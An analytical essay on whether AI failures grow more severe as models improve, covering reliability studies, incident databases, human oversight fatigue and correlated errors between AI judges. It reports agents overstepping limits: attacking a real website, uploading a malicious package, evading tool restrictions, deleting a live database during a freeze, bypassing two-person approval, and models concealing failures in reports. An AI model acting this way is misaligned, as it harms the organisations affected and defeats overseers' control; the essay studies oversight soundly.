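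Practice becomes harder to justify on cost as emergencies become rarer. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year, has one emergency per 100,000 flights, and spends £4 million a year on simulator training for it. The training costs £800,000 per emergency. If better automation makes emergencies ten times rarer, the same training costs £8 million per emergency, even though the pilots may need it more. The training may still be worthwhile if a crash would cost hundreds of millions. Much of the cost of automatic recovery, by contrast, is in designing and testing it once. That favours automating recovery in a large fleet of similar machines with a common, well-understood hazard. Practice makes more sense for a plant that has few copies and can fail in many different ways.

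## How the errors of general-purpose AI change as it improves

Automatic recovery suits hazards that engineers can describe in advance, such as flying into a hill. A general-purpose AI model does tasks as different as answering medical questions, repairing programs and filling in forms, so its developers cannot list all the ways it might fail. They can still measure how often it makes errors, whether it repeats the same ones, and how much harm follows. There are good recent data on the first two, but the data on harm are much poorer.

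### What average accuracy hides

Developers usually report a model's average accuracy on a set of test questions. Suppose two models score 98% on 100 tasks. One always fails the same two tasks, and the other has a 2% chance of failing each task every time it tries. With enough testing, a company could find the two tasks the first model fails and give them to someone else. It couldn't do this with the second model, which has only an 82% chance of doing a given task correctly ten times in a row. Average accuracy also counts a misspelt name and a deleted file as one error each.

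*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 models do elementary tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote four versions of each of 136 tasks and gave each version to every model six times. From the answers, they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

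The table shows five of the 18 models, made by OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The two middle columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right on a single try | Sometimes right in four tries | Wrong in all four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
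| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

The weakest model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to almost a third of the questions, and the strongest did so for hardly any, so better models are much less erratic on these tasks. It is less clear whether consistent or occasional errors last longer as models improve. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors were on questions it got wrong every time, but GPT-6.2 Sol, from the same company, had more questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

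Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. People made mistakes too. They got 91% of the original versions right without a calculator, and nobody tested them 16 times. Improvement was also uneven across tasks. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

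### Reliability and rule-breaking in agents

Miscounting coffee mugs does no damage, but an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, can do damage by acting on its errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, all older than the best models in the table. The agents did 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

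They measured whether agents behaved consistently, coped with these changes and knew when they were likely to be wrong. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the web and file tasks. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request.

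An agent that succeeds on a task with probability *p* gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. The score is 1, the maximum, if the agent always succeeds or never succeeds, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore gets a lower consistency score, even though it has become far more useful. This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

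Rabanser and colleagues also measured harm, which few tests of agents do. They gave the customer-service agents rules, such as checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount, and had a language model look for violations and rate them. Their measure of risk is:

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

The second factor is mean severity. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations by any model were of low or moderate severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

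This is the most direct evidence on whether AI errors get worse as models improve, and it gives no sign that they do. But it could easily miss a rare disaster. An agent that did something disastrous once in 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of avoiding it in all 130 attempts (26 tasks, five times each). The severity scale is also narrow, with 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a severe one. In real use, the worst violation might do thousands of times as much damage as a minor one.

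### Erratic and systematic errors

Erratic errors are easier to guard against than consistent ones when an answer can be checked before anyone acts on it. If a model randomly gets a sum wrong one time in ten, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 3%. Asking again does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if an agent has already done something irreversible.

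In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of error becomes more common as models improve and tasks get longer. They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias (a consistent tendency towards a wrong answer) and variance (the scatter between attempts). They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The tests included multiple-choice exams, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

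Errors were more erratic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, those longer than the median varied more, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions but tended to make more erratic ones on the hardest questions, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

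The result about size may come from the way they measured it. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that for multiple-choice questions the measure works out at roughly:

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ wrong answers

Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and gets each of the other five right eight times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, so its incoherence score is 10/60, or about 17%. The stronger model always gets five questions right and gets each of the others right nine times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer only 5 times, but those are its only errors, so it scores 100%. Its incoherence score is about six times as high, even though it departs from its usual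 answer half as often.

Graham and colleagues recalculated the trend with model size using four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge exam, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. These results leave little reason to think that larger models are more erratic in general.

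They did not retest the finding about longer reasoning, and their criticism probably does not explain it, because the measure tends to rise with accuracy and models mostly did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest. It remains uncertain whether longer reasoning makes errors more erratic. A model may reason for a long time because its answer is already uncertain, and when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, their errors became slightly less erratic in all but one case.

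Training can matter more than size. Graham and colleagues also asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 questions with a clear or important answer, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 given extra training on insecure code averaged about 2.4 and contradicted itself even about who it was.

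### What incident databases can show

None of these tests measured how much harm errors cause in real use. Public databases of AI incidents might. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe, which may be true, but the counts alone can't establish it.

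Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a count of AI incidents depends on how often AI causes harm per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The AI Index's count rose 2.4-fold in two years. If reporting stayed the same over that time, incidents per use rose by about a fifth if use doubled, but fell by about a fifth if use tripled. If use doubled and people also became twice as likely to report an incident, incidents per use fell by nearly 40%.

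The missing number is the amount of use, which is the denominator of an incident rate. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the mileage that companies report to California. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub. Use of AI agents is even harder to count, because one task may take a single step or hundreds, and may involve a test file or a company's bank account.

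The total also depends on the database. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents when a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 9,218.

Researchers have begun to rate the severity of incidents too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to score reports from the AI Incident Database on several kinds of harm. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. Only 314, about a fifth, were in the category for safety failures and limitations of AI systems. The largest category, malicious actors, had 567. A trend across the whole database would therefore reflect misuse of AI more than failures of the AI itself.

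The tracker's summary notes one rise in severity over the past seven years, in toxic and malicious content. The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving tools that generate video, voices or images grew to about half. The number of capability and robustness incidents may not have fallen, because if the total grows 2.4-fold, a category's share has to drop by almost 60% before its number falls.

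The severity scores are still experimental. The AI Incident Database calls the tool a proof of concept, and Time reported in January 2026 that nobody had fully validated it. Even perfect scores would reflect the bias of the news reports they are based on, which leave out many minor events. If journalists report fewer small AI mistakes as these become familiar, the average severity of recorded incidents will rise even if nothing else has changed.

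So the databases do not show whether the average AI error has become more harmful, nor can anyone calculate harm per use from them. One larger collection about agents does not help, because it does not record events. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, August 2026), a study of workplace agents, used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks. Wrong actions by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and loss of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3%. These percentages show what the model wrote when asked to imagine risks, and the model also assigned the severity labels. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible, but that does not show how often such things happen. The researchers added 233 observed cases only to help build their list of categories.

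### The same error with more access

Developers can provide better data than public databases because they hold records of what their own systems did, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had affected real organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but with only three incidents the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

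According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's test instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. These actions would have harmed nobody in a sealed simulation, so the harm was partly due to human error.

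The 481 million transcripts came from a later and much wider search. Dividing the incidents by that number would give a tiny rate, which would mean little without a count of the transcripts in which a model could have done harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to recall seeing someone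 who matched the description.

Anthropic said these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Outsiders cannot easily check the company's assessment of its own product, because it withheld the organisations' names and some details. The disclosure does show that a model can break a rule without doing much damage. A false tip wastes police time, but a model that submits forms just as readily on a website that moves money could do far more harm.

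Other agents have done more damage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database in July 2025, when no changes were allowed. The founder found out only afterwards. In the same year, an Amazon agent called Kiro, which was supposed to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It had inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. Wang and colleagues do not say what either incident cost.

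A chatbot with the same flaws could only have suggested deleting the database, and someone would have had to type the command. Harm can therefore grow when AI is allowed to act directly, even if its errors become rarer and are no worse in kind. Suppose an agent that works only on test copies wrongly deletes the copy in one of every 1,000 tasks, and restoring it costs £10. A better agent makes this mistake in only one of every 10,000 tasks, so the company lets it do a tenth of its tasks on live data, where a deletion costs £50,000. The average cost of deletions rises from 1p to about 50p per task, a fifty-fold increase, although the agent is ten times as reliable. If the company had kept the better agent on test copies, the cost would have fallen to 0.1p.

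Wang and colleagues found some support for this distinction in 695 public incidents involving agents. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. The cases with more autonomy included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. However, the collection contains only failures that caused harm and attracted public attention, so it cannot show how much more often autonomy leads to such outcomes.

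To find out whether the errors themselves are getting worse, researchers need to compare models that have the same access, as Rabanser and colleagues did in their customer-service test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's second-hand summary of an Anthropic safety report, describes a similar comparison. In coding tests that started a model partway through a response, the newer Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are far higher than in ordinary use. According to the same summary, the newer model tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses, which could still be up to 100,000 in every billion.

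### Which claims about severity have support

The best-supported claim is that an AI error can now do more harm than it used to, because companies let agents do more. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish this. It does not mean that the mistakes are inherently worse, and the few comparisons that give older and newer models the same access suggest that the newer ones make fewer harmful mistakes.

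Nobody has measured whether failures in real use have become more severe on average. Agents very probably cause more serious incidents than they used to, since few had access to live systems until recently, but the rate of severe failures per task is unknown.

Developers could measure that rate by recording how many tasks their agents did at each level of access, how many went seriously wrong, and how much the damage cost. To show that an agent with access to live databases destroys a database less than once per million tasks, a developer would need about three million such tasks without a loss, by the 3/*n* rule. The count would have to restart whenever the model or its permissions changed.

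## Which causes of the pattern carry over to general-purpose AI

Until developers publish how often their agents cause serious harm, predictions about AI have to rely on evidence from older automation. That evidence applies only if the conditions that led to past accidents also exist with general-purpose AI. For example, people's loss of practice at a task matters only where they have to take over when the automation fails.

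### Reasons to expect AI to escape

In Bainbridge's account, operators inherit the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, but general-purpose AI can attempt tasks nobody planned for. When ice blocked Flight 447's speed probes, the autopilot disconnected and left the problem to the crew. A coding agent that encounters an unfamiliar error can read the message, look up the documentation and try another approach. If AI becomes better than people at unusual cases as well as routine ones, people will seldom need to take over, and their loss of skill will matter much less.

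An AI backup also does not lose skill through disuse. A trained model consists of numbers that stay the same until someone changes them, so a model that has sat unused for a year works as it did before. Its developers can test it on thousands of simulated emergencies, far more than a pilot could practice in a career. When they find a mistake, they can correct it for every user at once, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.

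AI can say in ordinary language what it is about to do. The Strasbourg crew had to notice that a panel showed "-33" instead of "-3.3". An AI copilot could tell the crew that the aircraft was about to descend at 3,300 feet a minute and ask for confirmation.

Much office work can also be delayed or undone. A company can leave a contract unsigned for a day or restore yesterday's version of a file, so a slow recovery often does little harm. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of research into how people use Anthropic's agents, puts the share of irreversible actions at 0.8%.

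Driverless cars show that a machine can do at least one task without a human taking over. The rest of the case is incomplete. If irreversible actions are spread evenly, an agent that takes 100 actions per task will take at least one irreversible action in about 55% of its tasks, though many such actions, like sending an email, are harmless. A backup model keeps its abilities, but it may lack any information about software released since its training.

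The most serious gap is that an AI model usually gives no sign when it reaches the limits of its competence. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and by that standard a language model is worse than an autopilot. An autopilot that cannot continue disconnects and sounds an alarm, while a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that when strong models got the same medical question wrong, they tended to answer with high confidence.

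### People as the backup for AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to get their own work done while checking plans and actions that the agent produces faster than they can read them. They cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also get less practice at the work itself, which they need to understand to spot mistakes.

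Of the causes of this pattern, inattentive monitoring has the most direct evidence of carrying over to general-purpose AI. Complacency requires only that a system is usually right and that the person monitoring it has other things to do, and both conditions hold when people use AI agents. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The company acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention, and it reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of these requests.

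That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the commands were probably safe. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports on its blog that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

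If the testers' misses were unrelated to the classifier's, using both would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11% to 9.5%. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour automatic review, since it lets customers get more work out of the agent, but the gap between the testers' and the classifier's miss rates is very large. The test shows that repeated requests wear down attention, but it does not show that greater reliability does, because it did not compare reliable agents with unreliable ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions.

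The evidence for lost skill is weaker. The result of the Polish colonoscopy study has several competing explanations, and the experiment with programmers measured learning over only about an hour. General-purpose AI could erode skills in many occupations at once, a problem aviation did not have. An airline whose pilots are out of practice can hire others, but the people available to a hospital, a law firm or a software company might all have relied on the same kind of AI since university. This is an extrapolation from older automation, and nobody has shown it happening.

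People can misread a system's state even when it lacks the many modes of a cockpit. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its permissions, the files it has read and the tools it can reach, and a user may be wrong about any of these. Amazon's Kiro, for example, had inherited an engineer's access rights. An agent can explain its actions, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. An explanation is therefore most useful when someone can check it against a log of what the agent did.

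They also describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, the next version will produce more output like that. Each step is plausible, but they present the full loop as a possibility and report no case of it.

### Three objections and a harder one

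Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. There is some sign of adaptation, though. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that new users of Anthropic's agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, but they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, and the figures do not measure how many dangerous actions they missed.

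Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no display can supply a skill the user lacks. The air traffic experiment in Singapore suggests that good tools can help a great deal, since a side view of the aircraft greatly reduced the damage from bad advice. However, that display gave controllers information about the aircraft that was separate from the advice, which an agent's account of its own reasoning does not provide.

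Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining objection, that alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training AI on human approval rewards answers people like, including bad ones. Even a perfectly aligned agent could be wrong about the facts.

Anthropic's test raises the harder objection that people may be the wrong backup for some tasks. If a classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, improving the classifier may be more valuable than restoring users' attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks, but as a supplement to human review. Whether an AI checker can replace that review depends on whether it misses the same things as the AI it checks.

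### Using one model to check another

Suppose that two models each miss 1% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same case once in 10,000. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, both miss one case in 200, fifty times as many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

rate at which both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

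Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases. The one-in-200 example has a correlation of about 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.1 would produce a joint miss about once in 920 cases. When errors are rare, nearly all joint misses come from the correlation.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another test, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Matching wrong answers are the dangerous case when one model checks another, because differing answers would still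 reveal a problem.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

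Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. They compared five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with three leading commercial ones. The last two columns of the table show the formula above applied to their averages.

| Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Both judges in a pair wrong | One judge's errors that another catches |
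|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 40% |

This version of the pattern involves no people. The better models make far fewer errors, but another model of the same quality is less likely to catch each one. If their errors were unrelated, a second judge would catch 92% of the first judge's errors instead of about 40%. Using the better models is still much safer, because cases where both judges are wrong fall by more than two thirds.

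### Whether the correlation really rises with capability

Some of this correlation may come from how researchers measure it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed. But Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are independent. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the analysis will treat the questions it affects as hard.

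Two models may both fail on a question because it is hard or because they had similar training. The cause makes no difference to someone relying on the second model, but it matters when choosing a remedy. A different model may avoid a training flaw but still fail on a hard question. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the weaker models, the correlation among the leading models on the same test hardly changed.

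Mistakes in the answer key could be a bigger problem. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and two judges each make unrelated errors on 4% of the pairs. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, almost all because of the key. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference for the open-weight models, but those models made so many errors of their own that a few more would be hard to notice. As models improve, the key may account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

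There are also exceptions to the trend of more capable models sharing more errors. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, the weaker open-weight models shared the most failures and Claude Opus 4.7 had the most distinctive ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini (0.12), although a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Shared error is common enough that nobody should assume models fail independently. The evidence that shared error grows with capability is suggestive and comes mostly from tests with a fixed set of answers.

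### Why adding more models helps so little

Choosing a checker from another company does not reliably prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models from the same or different families judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, using different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. These models made so many errors that they would often have erred together even without any correlation. If errors were rarer, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared errors by a larger proportion.

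Adding more judges has sharply diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and adding more such judges could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But people's errors on the same items were considerably more independent.

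A vote among models can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others usually outvoted it when they shared a mistake.

Multiple-choice tests may make joint failure look rarer than it is in ordinary work, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large pool of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. Every model got ten of the questions wrong without options, but there was no question that every model got wrong with them. The ten can include questions where the models gave different wrong answers, so disagreement could still have alerted someone in some of those cases.

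A check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. Running a program, looking up the original document or checking an account balance can expose an error that every model shares. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when agreement among AI judges is untrustworthy and sends those cases for checking against sources. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents working together can reinforce one another's errors. This is a reason to have each checker reach its verdict before it sees the others'.

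Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the wrong statement and reject the right one, so finding no errors does not prove that the backup works.

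### When to expect the pattern

How much worse recovery can get depends on how good it was to begin with. A crew that recovers from 99% of failures crashes in only 1% of them, so its crash rate per failure can rise many times over. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later, so fatigue made a miss only about 1.14 times as likely. An agent that issued 13% fewer dangerous commands would have offset that increase. Where human review is already this poor, further decline cannot make serious failures much more common.

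The danger of lost skill is therefore greatest where experts now catch most errors, as experienced doctors or engineers may, but will stop practising that skill as AI improves. An organisation can check whether its reviewers are losing skill by planting known errors in the AI's work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and recording what share they catch each year. If detection stays high, better AI should reduce serious failures as well as minor ones. If it falls from 95% to 50%, each error becomes ten times as likely to get through, so the AI must make less than a tenth as many errors for fewer to get through than before.

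Drift and shared faults can raise the severe-failure rate even if reviewers stay alert. Drift can occur because each month without an incident makes it easier to give an agent more access. The growth in sessions without approval is consistent with drift, though it could also be a sensible response to better agents. Shared faults require many users on one system, and companies normally sell the same AI model to many customers.

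The pattern is least likely where an agent's access stays the same as it improves, where someone can undo its actions, and where tests that do not rely on another model's judgement can reveal mistakes before they do damage. A coding agent nearly meets these conditions if it works on a copy of a program, with good tests and a person who decides when to release the result. The same agent meets almost none of them if it can change a live payment system and only a similar model checks its work.
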